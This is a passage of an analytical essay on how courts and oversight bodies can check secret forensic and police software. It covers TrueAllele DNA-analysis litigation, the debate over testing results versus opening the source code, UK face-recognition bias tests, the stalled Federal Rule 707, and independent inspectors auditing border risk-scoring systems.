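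In *United States v. Lafon Ellis* (2021), in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania, Judge Donetta Ambrose ordered disclosure three weeks after the New Jersey ruling, which she said had persuaded her. She gave the parties two weeks to agree on terms. At first the defence team learned it would get a read-only iPad, with pen and paper for notes. In March, The Markup reported that the defence had won an electronic copy it could run and test.

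The two sides were still arguing in September 2021, when the judge took steps to appoint a special master, an outsider with technical expertise, to settle the dispute (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania, *United States v. Ellis*, 2021). The filings that the Third Circuit cites for the experts' review date from January 2022, nearly a year after the original order.

On paper, the protective order allowed a generous review, covering the source code for the version used in Ellis's case, all the software it depended on, the development records, and every bug and unexpected result from the original validation study. What the experts actually received was two computers, according to *Litigating DNA Software Panel* (Matthews, 2022), a set of notes written for a seminar of defence lawyers.

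The first computer had a working copy of TrueAllele. The experts could put data in and read the results, but could not see how the program produced them. The second had source code that they could read but not build into a working program. Some files were missing, as were many of the outside components that the order had expressly included. Someone had moved the files out of their folders into one place, so the experts could not tell which belonged together. The computer ran an operating system that Cybergenetics did not normally use to build TrueAllele, and there were no build instructions. Matthews compared the first machine to a running car with a locked bonnet and the second to a heap of parts from a dismantled one.

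The experts wanted to follow Ellis's data through the code one step at a time with a debugger, a standard programming tool, because a fault may appear only with particular data. With the computers they had, they could not tell which parts of the code had processed his sample, and according to Matthews one of the prosecution's experts agreed. They also could not confirm that the code on the second computer had produced the program on the first. The version numbers matched, but a programmer can change the code without changing the number.

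Prosecutors replied that the experts could test individual functions and run the working copy on a public set of DNA profiles from Rutgers University. They said that letting the experts build the whole program would put Cybergenetics at too much risk. Matthews could not see why building the program endangered the company's secrets any more than reading its code did. That seems right, since an expert who wanted to steal the method could do it by reading the code. The restriction mainly prevented the experts from testing the program.

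Her account comes from one side of the dispute. But the Third Circuit also noted that the defence expert had wanted more access than he received, and the order shows that the judge intended the defence to have the missing components.

Matthews advises lawyers to ask for the vendor's own programming environment, with searchable code, a debugger and any databases the program uses. She also recommends that the order let experts bring in test data, copy short passages into their notes and work together remotely. Many protective orders come from patent lawsuits, where the reviewer only has to find out whether one company copied another's code, but someone checking for errors has to run the code.

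Even a perfect court order does not provide money for the review. In *Fair*, a Washington murder case, Adams told the judge that a 200-hour review would cost about $40,000 and take several months, and that a specialist firm would charge hundreds of thousands of dollars. Adams estimated that 20 hours would give a general impression of the code's quality but would not allow a thorough check of how the program models DNA. Few public defenders could afford the longer reviews for one client in a gun case.

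Ellis pleaded guilty, so no jury heard what the experts thought of TrueAllele. The plea is little evidence for or against the software, since defendants plead guilty for many reasons. But it meant that the best-documented attempt to examine the code ended without a public finding.

### What sealing hides from everyone else

In *State of Washington v. Emanuel Fair*, a protective order prevented Adams, an expert called by the defence, from describing the potential issues he had found in a competing program. Fair's lawyers wanted TrueAllele's code, and called Adams because he had already examined its competitor, STRmix, under that order. He had worked on a computer with no internet connection, without recording or storage devices, while an armed guard watched him. Judge Mariane Spearman of the Superior Court of Washington for King County recorded that in 30 hours he had found potential issues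 that "negatively affected the functioning of the software" and that he could not have learned of in any other way.

STRmix's developers dispute that Adams said this. In a statement about the New Jersey ruling, STRmix (2021) quoted a transcript in which Adams agreed, when a lawyer asked, that he had learned things from the code that he could not have learned elsewhere, and that they were important for understanding how STRmix worked. An expert could say the same about a program with no faults. But the transcript's file name is dated September 2016, and the judge's hearing began on 31 October, so Adams may have said more on another day.

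Only a few people can settle the question, and the order stops Adams from doing so. The Appellate Division repeated the judge's version in *Pickett* as a reason for opening TrueAllele's code, so part of the evidence for disclosure in New Jersey is a disputed summary of a review that the judges there could not examine. The judge's version did not help Fair. Spearman decided in January 2017 that his lawyers had not said specifically enough what the code might reveal, and that the likely harm to Cybergenetics outweighed the code's usefulness.

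STRmix offers a less confrontational model. Its Defence Access Policy lets defence experts inspect the source code without first persuading a judge, provided they sign a non-disclosure agreement. By February 2021 experts had done so three times. The developers say that none of those reviews found a coding error that affected performance, although the program contained some at the time. This is a better starting point than years of litigation, but a private agreement can silence an expert as effectively as a court order can, and the public has to rely on the company's account of what the reviewers found.

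The *Anderson* appeal showed that judges may hold this silence against a later defendant. Hunter Anderson wanted TrueAllele's code for his gun case. The trial court's 2023 ruling names his two expert witnesses as Adams and Matthews, who had both worked for the defence in *Ellis*. The Third Circuit noted in a footnote to its 2026 decision that an expert who had reviewed the code in *Ellis* did not connect any particular problem to TrueAllele when he testified for Anderson. It added that Anderson had not asked for relief from the *Ellis* order so that he could present one. The judges thought this showed that his demand for the whole code had little merit.

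The second point is a fair criticism. Judges can loosen protective orders, as one in New York did when she unsealed FST's code, and Anderson's lawyers could have asked for this. The expert's silence proves much less. He may have found nothing, been unable to find anything in code that nobody could build, or found something he was not allowed to repeat. A court that has not read the sealed material cannot tell which. Together with *Chubbs*, the footnote puts defendants who have not seen the code in an awkward position, because they must explain what is wrong with it and the experts who have seen it may not be free to help them.

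Better-drafted orders could solve part of this problem. An order could let experts share their findings with any defence team that accepts the same terms, or require the vendor to tell every lab that uses the program about a confirmed fault. Judges could also publish a short summary of what a review covered and whether it found anything, without including the code. These terms would do the vendor little harm, because competitors can rarely copy a program from a description of an error.

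### Letting someone else look instead

Courts can also withhold the secret from both the affected person and their expert, and show it to someone the court trusts. European data protection law now requires a version of this when companies claim trade secrecy. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit check had rated her a poor risk. When she asked how the check worked, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which ran it, claimed trade secrecy.

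The EU Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. A formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. If a company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two interests and decides how much the person may see. National law may not give trade secrets automatic priority.

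This is easier on the individual than *Pickett*, because she does not need an expert or a criminal charge and does not have to prove a particular need before an official will look at the material. However, the official may not know what to look for. A judge can decide whether a document deserves protection, but is unlikely to notice that a program drops some of the data before calculating its result. The ruling also interprets the EU's general data protection regulation, which does not apply when police process data to investigate crime. The separate directive for police gives people a right to see their data, but not the same right to an explanation of automated decisions.

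British courts use special advocates when the state itself wants secrecy. A special advocate is a security-cleared barrister who represents the interests of a person excluded from part of a hearing. Parliament created the role in 1997 for immigration appeals involving national security, and in 2013 it extended closed hearings to civil claims more generally. The advocate sees the secret material, can question the government's witnesses, and can argue that the government should disclose more. After reading the material, however, the advocate may not discuss the case with the excluded person without the court's permission.

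The person must therefore learn enough beforehand to help the special advocate. *AF (No 3)* (2009) concerned men under control orders, which restricted people without imprisoning them. The House of Lords held that each man had to know enough about the allegations to give his special advocate effective instructions. Lawyers call the summary that provides this information the gist. The government may withhold its sources and the details, but the hearing is unfair if the gist contains only general assertions and the case depends decisively on the secret material.

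The harm done by the ban on talking to the client depends on what is secret. A defendant in a DNA case can rarely help an expert to read source code, so little is lost if they never discuss it. A traveller flagged by a risk-scoring system may be the only person who knows that it confused her with somebody else, or that a trip had an innocent reason, so the gist could help her more than the code. Special advocates would also need technical help to challenge such a system, but in 2011 they complained that they had no practical ability to call evidence of their own.

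The gist rule is also weakest at the border. The British courts have not extended it to deportation and exclusion cases based on national security, because the European Convention's guarantee of a fair hearing does not cover immigration decisions. Someone kept out of the country on secret evidence can have a special advocate arguing for them and still not learn what the evidence was.

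## The case for testing results instead of opening the software

The disputes over read-only iPads and missing files matter only if an expert can learn something from the code that a test cannot reveal. Vendors deny this, and most American judges who have ruled on TrueAllele agree. They think a court should ask how often the program is right, which a validation study can measure using samples from known people.

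### Why tests might be enough

Running a program gives more direct evidence of how it behaves than reading its source code. Code can be untidy and still give correct results, or be well written but implement a bad statistical model. A test on DNA from known people can catch a wrong answer whether the cause is the code, the model or the settings. Testing also takes less expert time, since an expert with a working copy can start straight away without spending hundreds of hours on the code.

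*Declaration of Mark W. Perlin*, a court statement from January 2022, calls it "wholly unrealistic" to expect useful information from reading TrueAllele's 170,000 lines of code. Perlin points out that the developers of its rival STRmix found their own coding faults by comparing the program's output with a known control, and only then looked for the line responsible. His company lets defendants run TrueAllele for free, including over the internet. It has published the core mathematics, and he says at least ten other groups have built software on the same approach. The program also works out which genotypes could be in a mixture before it sees the suspect's profile, so it cannot skew its results towards him. Perlin lists fourteen cases in which people used TrueAllele to challenge convictions.

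Some of Perlin's points are weaker. His estimate that reading the whole program would take eight and a half years assumes a very slow reader. *Declaration of Nathaniel Adams and Jeanna Matthews*, written for the defence in the *Ellis* case, cites research that puts the rate at about 200 lines an hour. At that speed the job would take 850 hours, or about five months of full-time work, and reviewers use software tools to go straight to the parts that matter. Perlin also notes that nobody demands the code of Microsoft Excel, which crime labs rely on too. But Excel has an enormous number of users who might notice a wrong sum, while TrueAllele is used by a few labs whose analysts cannot do its calculations by hand.

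### *United States v. Anderson*

The fullest judicial defence of testing is the Third Circuit's decision of 26 March 2026 in *United States v. Anderson*. Pennsylvania police found a gun in a bag that also held Hunter Anderson's identity card and two loaded magazines. The state crime lab could not say whether the DNA mixture on the gun included his. Cybergenetics ran the lab's data through its TrueAllele software, which gave a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion.

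Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence allows expert testimony only if it comes from reliable methods. Under the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert*, the trial judge checks this before a jury hears the evidence. The judge considers whether anyone can test the method, how often it errs, what standards govern it, whether other scientists have reviewed it, and whether the field accepts it. The prosecution has to show that the method is more likely than not to be reliable, but not that its answer is correct.

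After a two-day hearing, the trial judge admitted the result, and the Third Circuit agreed. Prosecutors had identified 42 validation studies, eight of them peer-reviewed. A 2014 study by Perlin and Virginia's forensic science department gave a false-positive rate of 0.005%, whereas he put the error rate for human analysts at between 2% and 6%. Cybergenetics had also run the data from the gun through five programs written by others, and all gave similar ratios.

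The judges gave weight to what the defence had received:

- a description of the algorithm
- a computer running TrueAllele, with the DNA profiles from the gun and from Anderson
- about 27,000 other DNA profiles from a university laboratory, to use as test data
- records of how Cybergenetics had tested the program's two main parts
- a log of changes to the source code, including bug fixes
- the results from the five other programs

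Anderson still wanted the source code. The judges refused because the question under Rule 702 was whether anyone could test TrueAllele, and his experts could. They called the request "a fishing expedition" and considered the argument that code often contains errors little more than speculation. One defence expert had testified that programmers make an average of six errors per thousand lines, which would mean about a thousand errors in TrueAllele. But an average for all software cannot show that any of those errors changes a likelihood ratio, and the defence had no test result suggesting that one did.

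The refusal left open whether a defendant could get the code under other rules. The judges wrote that "*Daubert* is not a criminal discovery device", and pointed to rules that make prosecutors hand over evidence, including anything that helps the defence. Those rules mostly cover information that the prosecution team holds, however, and Cybergenetics does not give its code to the police.

The judges also left several objections for cross-examination at trial, including Perlin's role in the studies and whether his company had met the industry's standards. But Anderson pleaded guilty instead of going to trial, on condition that he could appeal the ruling on the DNA evidence, and received 78 months in prison. Ellis had pleaded guilty too. A defendant who expects jurors to hear a figure in the trillions has a strong reason to take a deal, so the cross-examination that the judges relied on may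 rarely happen.

### Testing a method and testing a program

Heimdahl and Matthews object that the studies test the wrong thing. Software engineers distinguish *validation*, which checks whether the developers built the right system, from *verification*, which checks whether they built it correctly. In their view, TrueAllele's studies give some support to its statistical method but do not show that its 170,000 lines of code carry out that method correctly on every input.

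A program that adds up all the whole numbers from 1 to whatever number the user enters can use a sound method and still fail. It might give the right total for 92,672 but a wrong one for 92,689, because the total has become too large for the space the programmer set aside. A crane that lifts a heavy boat will also lift a lighter one, but software can fail on one input and work on those either side of it. Verification means deliberately looking for such cases. The standard for airliner software, for example, requires evidence that tests have run every line of code.

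The judges answered that source code is "just a compilation of words and programmer syntax" that implements the algorithm, and that the defence already had the algorithm. This assumes that the code does implement the algorithm, which Heimdahl and Matthews question. The judges had a stronger argument when they said that Anderson's experts could feed his own data into the working copy. That tests the program on the exact input that matters, though it only helps if the experts can recognise a wrong answer.

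Anderson also argued that computer scientists do not accept TrueAllele as reliable. The judges held that computer scientists' opinions did not count towards "general acceptance", because the relevant field was forensic DNA identification. They worried that a rule including software engineers would have no limit, since nearly all scientists use software. But a court could distinguish between using a spreadsheet and relying on a program for a calculation no analyst can check. Forensic scientists are the right people to judge the statistical model, and software engineers the program. The court heard from both but counted only the forensic scientists' opinions.

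Validation also covers only the version tested. According to Adams and Matthews, New York City's medical examiner's office found a defect in FST after finishing its validation study, and then changed the program. Its peer-reviewed article, submitted afterwards, mentioned neither the defect nor the change. In February 2014, Cybergenetics changed how TrueAllele calculates the final ratio because, according to Perlin, the old calculation could understate it about tenfold. He calls the change an improvement, and the understatement would have favoured defendants. But two peer-reviewed validations based on real casework had already appeared, in 2011 and 2013, so a program can pass such studies while producing figures about ten times too low.

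### Checking a number with no known answer

The New Jersey judges in *Pickett* worried that there is no true value to compare a likelihood ratio with. Heimdahl and Matthews think a lab would probably fail to notice a ratio that was a million times too high. They also cite a case in which Cybergenetics analysed one sample four times and got ratios of 389 million, 1.9 billion, 6.03 billion and 17.8 billion. Perlin reported 6.03 billion as the centre of the range. Programs of this type use random sampling, so some variation is normal, but the highest figure was 46 times the lowest.

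Testers can also check the average of a program's likelihood ratios, which should be 1 when the program compares one sample with many unrelated people. In the earlier example of the knife, 7% of strangers have a pair of alleles that fits, and each of them gets a ratio of 1 ÷ 0.07. The other 93% get 0, so the average is 1. At most one stranger in 1,000 can get a ratio of 1,000 or more, because a larger share would push the average above 1. A tester can therefore generate 100,000 random profiles and count how many score 1,000 or more. If 500 do, when there should be no more than 100, the program is overstating the evidence. Perlin says his company includes a comparison with non-contributors in the material it gives the defence.

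A program that settled on the wrong combination of alleles would also pass the check, since few strangers would happen to have that combination. The rule covers only unrelated people. The innocent brother of the man who held the gun shares much of his DNA, so a program that passes could still give the brother a high score.

No one can count errors at a ratio of 11.5 trillion either, which is more than a thousand times the number of people alive. Perlin told the court that a false match this strong would happen about once in 146 trillion comparisons. That figure must come from a model of how the program behaves, and the risk of a mislabeled sample is certainly far greater. Still, jurors would probably convict on 11.5 million as readily as on 11.5 trillion. The exact value matters more when the ratio is a few hundred or a few thousand, and a tester can count how many strangers reach a ratio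 that low.

In Anderson's case, five other programs gave results similar to TrueAllele's, which is the best answer to the objection that there is no correct value. Separate teams are unlikely to have made the same coding mistake, so the similarity makes a serious bug in TrueAllele much less probable there. The programs could still share a mistaken assumption, such as the number of contributors. Cybergenetics also ran the comparison itself, and the judges did not say how similar the ratios were. In Chubbs's case, TrueAllele's figure was about 65 times STRmix's.

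### Who runs the tests

Anyone who relies on tests instead of code needs to trust the testers. Perlin co-wrote seven of the eight peer-reviewed studies in Anderson's case. According to Heimdahl and Matthews, the other one includes thanks to him and two of his colleagues for their guidance. The judges thought this mattered little because the journals' reviewers were independent. But reviewers usually read a paper without repeating its experiments, so they can't easily tell whether a developer chose samples that suited the program.

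The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology made this criticism in 2016, writing that testing should involve research groups "not connected with the developers of the methods and with no stake ..." Validation studies have multiplied since then, but the complaint has not gone away. In December 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology published the final version of its review of DNA mixture analysis. It dropped the 2021 draft's concern about a lack of "established and accepted criteria" for complex mixtures with little DNA, but kept the finding that there was too little public data for an outside, independent assessment of these programs.

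Defense lawyers had already used the draft with some success. In *United States v. Russell* (2024), the Ninth Circuit relied on it in ruling that a trial judge's failure to hold a *Daubert* hearing on STRmix was not a harmless mistake. The Third Circuit replied that the final report had deleted one of the concerns, and that outside review had never been a condition of reliability. That is a fair reading of the law, but the missing data weakens the scientific case for testing more than the missing code does, because advocates of testing ask everyone else to rely on the results.

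The gap would be fairly easy to fill without revealing any code. Developers and labs could publish the data from their validation studies, and vendors could let independent researchers run the software. A company that asks courts to judge its product by test results has no good reason to choose who may test it. In his 2022 statement, Perlin offered TrueAllele to crime labs and "other interested parties" for a base fee of $40,000, but Cybergenetics had refused Wexler's group a research licence the year before.

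### Face recognition

Face recognition is in one respect easier to test than DNA software. Two photographs either show the same person or they don't, so testers always have a correct answer to compare with. Readers also learn less from its source code than from that of DNA software, because the code doesn't include the weights.

*R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020) is the leading British case. Ed Bridges, a campaigner from Cardiff, challenged the force's use of cameras that compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. The supplier, NEC, would not disclose the data on which it had trained the software, so the force could not check whether some groups were missing from it. The Court of Appeal accepted that NEC might have good commercial reasons for withholding the data. But it held that the force had breached its own duty under equality law to find out whether the software was biased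 by race or sex, because it had never checked this itself or had anyone else do so.

The police force had reviewed the system's alerts, but it almost immediately deleted the faces of people who triggered no alert. So nobody could say what share of Black passers-by, or of women, the system had wrongly flagged. The judges also ruled the deployments unlawful on other grounds, including officers' discretion over whom to put on the watchlist.

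*Bridges* supports the case for testing. The police force did not have the software's error rate for each group, which testers can measure with volunteers and without the training data. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, later tested NEC's software in this way and published the results in 2023. The software reports a face only if its similarity score reaches a set threshold. NPL found no significant difference between ethnic groups at the strictest thresholds, but more false alerts for Black people at lower thresholds.

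The most recent tests confirm how much the threshold matters. In December 2025 the Home Office published the NPL's evaluation of the software that British forces use to search the Police National Database, which holds more than 19 million custody photographs. The software was a 2020 version from Cognitec, which had updated it several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. At a lower threshold, searches wrongly produced a candidate for 0.04% of white subjects, 4% of Asian subjects and 5.5% of Black subjects, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The rate for Black women was particularly high.

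A minister later told the House of Lords that the bias arose only in "a limited set of circumstances", as Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics* (2026) records. But police chose those circumstances. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that forces successfully lobbied to keep using a system they knew to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. In the Information Commissioner's Office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the data protection regulator's deputy commissioner said the office had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. The test found the fault without Cognitec's code or training data, but it did little good while the results stayed with people who had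 a reason to ignore them.

The Home Office said that it had since bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias. That does not rule out bias, because a small test can miss a real difference. The Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Idemia facial recognition algorithm* (2025) describes another NPL test, of an algorithm from the company Idemia for a new national matching service. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* describes a third evaluation, of Corsight's Apollo 4, which scans faces in real time.

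Testing the software also leaves out the people who use it. In November 2026 the police inspectorate for England and Wales reported on searches of stored images. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises coverage in the Guardian, inspectors found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Some officers had uploaded blurred photographs or photographs of several people, and some investigators did not know that a match was only an investigative lead. Laboratory testers can measure the effect of blurred photographs, but only if someone tells them that officers use them. A week earlier, the Home Office had promised new legislation and an independent watchdog in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

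Border systems that score travellers have no correct answers to test against, but a tester with a working copy could change one detail of an application, such as nationality, and see how much the score changed. This would show which details the system penalises, but not whether the penalties are accurate.

### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applied in *Anderson* because Perlin testified as an expert. It is less clear what test applies when a prosecutor offers a machine's output through a witness who, in the words of the federal judiciary's evidence committee, merely "pressed the button". The committee gives face recognition as an example. Its proposed Rule 707 would have held such output to the same reliability test as an expert's opinion.

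The committee invited public comments from August 2025 to February 2026. Critics said the term "machine-generated" was too broad or that there was no problem to solve yet, while the ACLU and the New York City Bar Association said prosecutors were already presenting AI results without experts. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes a redraft that covers only artificial intelligence. The redraft would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its result, and would require notice to the other side.

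The draft's explanatory note partly accepts the case for testing, since it would let "convincing validation tests" replace the expert in exceptional circumstances. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, a judge should usually exclude the evidence, although the party offering it could overcome this with an expert's account of the training and studies showing a low error rate. The note also lists questions that a court like the Third Circuit treats as optional: whether the tests resembled the case at hand, whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, and whether researchers can get a licence to do so.

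On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to put the redraft out for comment, and in June its parent committee sent the proposal back for further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule was needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* has since reported that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

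## The case for inspectors with security clearance

Rule 707 would have applied only to evidence that a party offers in court, so it would not have covered secret border scores or face matches that police use only as investigative leads. A closed oversight body, which is independent and has legal access to secret material, could check such systems. Many democracies already have one to oversee their intelligence services, and the proposal would create a similar inspector for police and border software.

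### What inspectors can see that courts cannot

Inspectors from a closed oversight body can choose which systems to examine from the agency's own list, without waiting for a defendant to complain.

Inspectors with security clearance can also examine a whole programme. In 2024, inspectors from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office, which oversees covert investigations in Britain, visited every police undercover unit in the country to interview staff and check a selection of operations (*Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024*, 2025). Seeing many cases lets inspectors count how often a mistake happens, which a defendant's expert cannot do from a single case.

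Some inspectors with security clearance can also follow information from one agency to another. Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) can look across the federal government. It often studies one agency at a time. NSIRA's *Review of the Communications Security Establishment's Targeting Activities* (2026) will examine whether the country's electronic spy agency directs its work at Canadians, which the law forbids. But NSIRA has also reviewed how that agency works with the domestic intelligence service, which its predecessors had no authority to do. This matters for watchlists, because one agency may supply a name that another agency's software then matches to the wrong person.

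Finally, inspectors can return, which matters because vendors update software often and a system that passes an inspection may behave differently a year later. In December 2025, NSIRA began checking whether the government had carried out 2022 recommendations about intelligence warrants. By contrast, the expert review of TrueAllele in the *Ellis* case ended when the defendant pleaded guilty.

Inspectors can do all this without showing the system to anyone who might evade it, so a government has less reason to refuse. But the public has to trust the inspectors, so the design of the inspection body matters a lot.

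### Comparing five bodies

The table compares five existing bodies. IPCO has judges, called Judicial Commissioners, who approve warrants. It also has inspectors and a Technology Advisory Panel of outside experts. The Netherlands divides the work between the TIB, which rules on the intelligence services' most intrusive powers before they use them, and the CTIVD, which reviews their conduct afterwards. Norway's parliament elects the members of the EOS Committee, which is named after the Norwegian words for intelligence, surveillance and security.

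| | NSIRA (Canada) | IPCO (UK) | TIB (Netherlands) | CTIVD (Netherlands) | EOS Committee (Norway) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | Reviews any federal national security or intelligence activity | Approves the most intrusive covert powers; inspects about 600 public authorities | Checks ministers' permissions for special powers | Reviews the two intelligence services; handles complaints | Reviews intelligence, surveillance and security services; handles complaints |
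| Access | Everything except Cabinet confidences | Can compel disclosure | The application and any further details it requests | Direct access to the services' information | Files and premises, with special rules for the most sensitive foreign intelligence |
| Technical staff | Technologists on its staff | Panel of six part-time experts | Technical expert among its members | Technical specialists on its staff | Technologists on its staff |
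| Power to stop | None; it recommends | Can refuse warrants; otherwise recommends | Its refusal is binding | Mostly recommends; binding in complaints and some cyber operations | None; it criticises and recommends |
| Public summary | Edited reports on individual reviews | Annual report | Annual report | Public reports, with secret annexes where needed | Annual report to parliament |
| Police or border agencies | Both, for national security work only | Both, for covert powers only | Neither | Only staff working for the intelligence services | The police security service, but not ordinary police |

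The last row shows the biggest gap. These mandates depend on whether the work involves national security or covert powers, not on whether the agency uses risky software. If Canada's federal police searched a face database for a shoplifter, NSIRA would have no authority over the search. IPCO's interest in AI covers tools that help officers apply for covert powers, carry out authorised operations or handle the data they collect. That probably includes covert cameras that follow a suspect by face recognition, but not a detective's routine search of custody photographs.

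Norwegian law also normally excludes activities concerning people who do not live in Norway, unless there are special reasons to look at them. At the border, this rule would leave out most foreign travellers, though it may be sensible for a committee that oversees intelligence services.

Britain has a separate inspector for borders, the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, who monitors the efficiency, effectiveness and consistency of border functions, according to ICIBI's *Privacy information notice* (2024). A cleared inspector for traveller-risk software could be created by extending that office's powers and technical staff, or by widening the mandate of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO). Either way, Parliament would have to decide that the software itself needs inspecting.

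A right of access does little if the agency being inspected decides what is relevant. During a 2023 inspection, IPCO learned of documents that Britain's Foreign Office had cited in applications for overseas operations. It asked to see them, and in July 2024 the foreign secretary refused, saying they were outside IPCO's remit. This was the first refusal by any public authority. The commissioner then used his legal powers to make a formal demand, and a new foreign secretary handed the documents over in September. NSIRA's right of access is weaker in one respect, because the law excludes Cabinet confidences. If ministers had approved a risk-scoring system on the basis of a Cabinet paper, NSIRA could examine the system but not the paper.

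Inspectors also need someone who understands the technology. Muffy Calder, the computer scientist who chairs Britain's panel, told Computer Weekly's *Watching the watchers* that members help inspectors phrase questions and understand the answers. But the panel only advises, and its six members are each contracted for 20 days a year. That totals 120 days, or roughly half of one full-time job, although Calder says she works more than her 20. This is enough time to advise on an inspection but not to test software at dozens of police forces.

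The power to stop an activity is the hardest part of the model to apply to software. British judges can refuse a warrant, and if they reject one that an agency has already used in an emergency, the activity must stop. A score that sends a traveller for a bag search needs no warrant, so a judge has nothing to refuse. Dutch law comes closer, because the TIB must check the intelligence services' permission before they run certain automated analyses of intercepted data. A border version could require approval before an agency turns on a risk-scoring system or substantially changes it.

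One reason to separate approval from review is that a body might be reluctant to find fault with a system it approved. Canada and the Netherlands both separate them. The Office of the Intelligence Commissioner's *2025 Annual Report* describes a commissioner who decides whether to approve certain intelligence authorisations, while NSIRA reviews what happens afterwards. IPCO does both, and is building a feature that lets its judges flag a warrant for inspectors to revisit. I would not expect separate bodies to share doubts as easily unless the law required it.

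Public summaries differ mainly in who controls the final text. IPCO's annual report goes to the prime minister, who decides in consultation with IPCO whether to leave anything out. The commissioner said that nothing had been too sensitive to include for 2024. He signed the report in July 2025, but it came out only in December, almost a year after the period it covers. NSIRA publishes short accounts of individual reviews. Its summary of how the two Canadian intelligence agencies work together reported three instances of non-compliance and several recommendations but didn't describe any operation, so readers can't judge how serious the non-compliance was.

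### Canada's review of AI

NSIRA is now applying this model to AI. On 27 October 2025 its chair, the retired Supreme Court judge Marie Deschamps, announced a review in a letter to the prime minister and twelve other ministers. She copied in the heads of the border agency, the federal police and less obvious organisations such as the food inspection agency.

In its 2025 letter, *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, NSIRA says it will examine how departments define, use and govern AI in national security and intelligence work. The letter cites NSIRA's right to all information that departments hold, including classified and legally privileged material but not Cabinet confidences. NSIRA may ask for documents, interviews or access to systems, and the review "may also include independent inspections of some technical systems."

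Technical inspections would be the most important part of the review, because staff can describe only the faults they know about. But the letter does not promise inspections. It says the review will provide a baseline for later work and highlight gaps or risks, so the result may be closer to a survey of what agencies use than a test of whether particular systems work.

The federal police welcomed NSIRA's review, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Spy watchdog reviewing Canadian security agencies' use of artificial intelligence* (2026). In 2024, a government advisory group asked the security agencies to publish detailed descriptions of their AI systems, and the two main intelligence agencies replied that their mandates limited what they could disclose. Unlike the advisory group, NSIRA can see this information. In July 2026, NSIRA still listed the review as in progress, and it does not appear to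 have published any findings. New Zealand's 2026 review of AI is the closest parallel.

### How a confidential audit could work

Suppose a border agency uses software to choose which arriving passengers to search for smuggled goods. An oversight body with NSIRA's access and its own engineers decides to audit it.

The inspectors first ask for the contract, the dates when each version was in use, the settings, the information the software uses about each traveller, and the results of any earlier tests. They also ask for complaints and the instructions that officers receive. IPCO (2025) published an aid, written by its technology panel, to help people judge whether using AI is proportionate. It contains questions for each stage of an AI model's life, such as what biases the data might contain and what happens after a bad outcome. IPCO (2025) says it is mainly interested in whether AI increases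 the number of people under investigation or the intrusion into their privacy. A tool could do well on both counts and still pick the wrong people, so these inspectors add their own questions about accuracy.

The inspectors then visit the agency. An engineer checks that the program on the agency's server is the one the vendor tested. The inspectors copy the logs themselves, because an agency that selects the records can influence what the inspection finds. If they suspect tampering, they also ask for the model's weights.

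Inspectors with a working copy of the system can change one detail at a time, such as nationality, to see what it penalises. They also need to know how often searches find something to judge whether a penalty is justified.

Suppose the software scores a million passengers in a month and flags 20,000 of them. Officers search everyone flagged and find smuggled goods on 600, or 3%. For comparison, the inspectors have officers search 5,000 randomly chosen passengers whom the software did not flag, and they find goods on 25, or 0.5%. Flagged passengers are therefore six times as likely to be carrying smuggled goods as unflagged ones. But 0.5% of the 980,000 unflagged passengers is 4,900 people, so the software flagged only 600 of about 5,500 smugglers, or 11%. Because the random sample produced only 25 finds, the true share could be between about 8% and 16%.

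The same records can reveal bias. If 5,000 of the flagged passengers share a nationality and officers found goods on only 50 of them, the success rate for that group is 1%, compared with 3.7% for the other flagged passengers. The software is probably overestimating the risk from that nationality. An ordinary defence expert could not collect these figures.

A drawback of random searches is that officers would search 5,000 people without suspicion. Many border agencies already do some random checks, so inspectors could start with those records. The method also works only when a search can show whether the system was right, so it would not help with visa refusals.

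A face recognition audit would be simpler. Inspectors could add photographs of volunteers to a copy of the database and search for them at the threshold officers actually use. They could also randomly sample the pictures officers had uploaded. Then they would follow some searches through to the arrest to see whether anyone had looked for other evidence.

The agency then reviews a draft to correct errors and point out anything too sensitive to publish. The full report goes to the agency and its minister. The public summary could cover what kind of system the agency uses, what information it relies on, how often its flags led to a find, what the inspectors recommended and whether the agency agreed. It would leave out the system's weights and exact threshold.

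The agency and the inspectors would probably disagree about publishing the 11% figure. The agency might say that it would encourage smugglers, while the inspectors might say that the public should know how little the searches achieve. A body that needs the agency's permission to publish will usually lose this argument. I think the law should therefore let the inspectors publish unless the minister gives specific reasons for withholding a passage, and should let them say that a passage is missing. The inspectors would return after the next major update and repeat the tests.

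### Objections to the design

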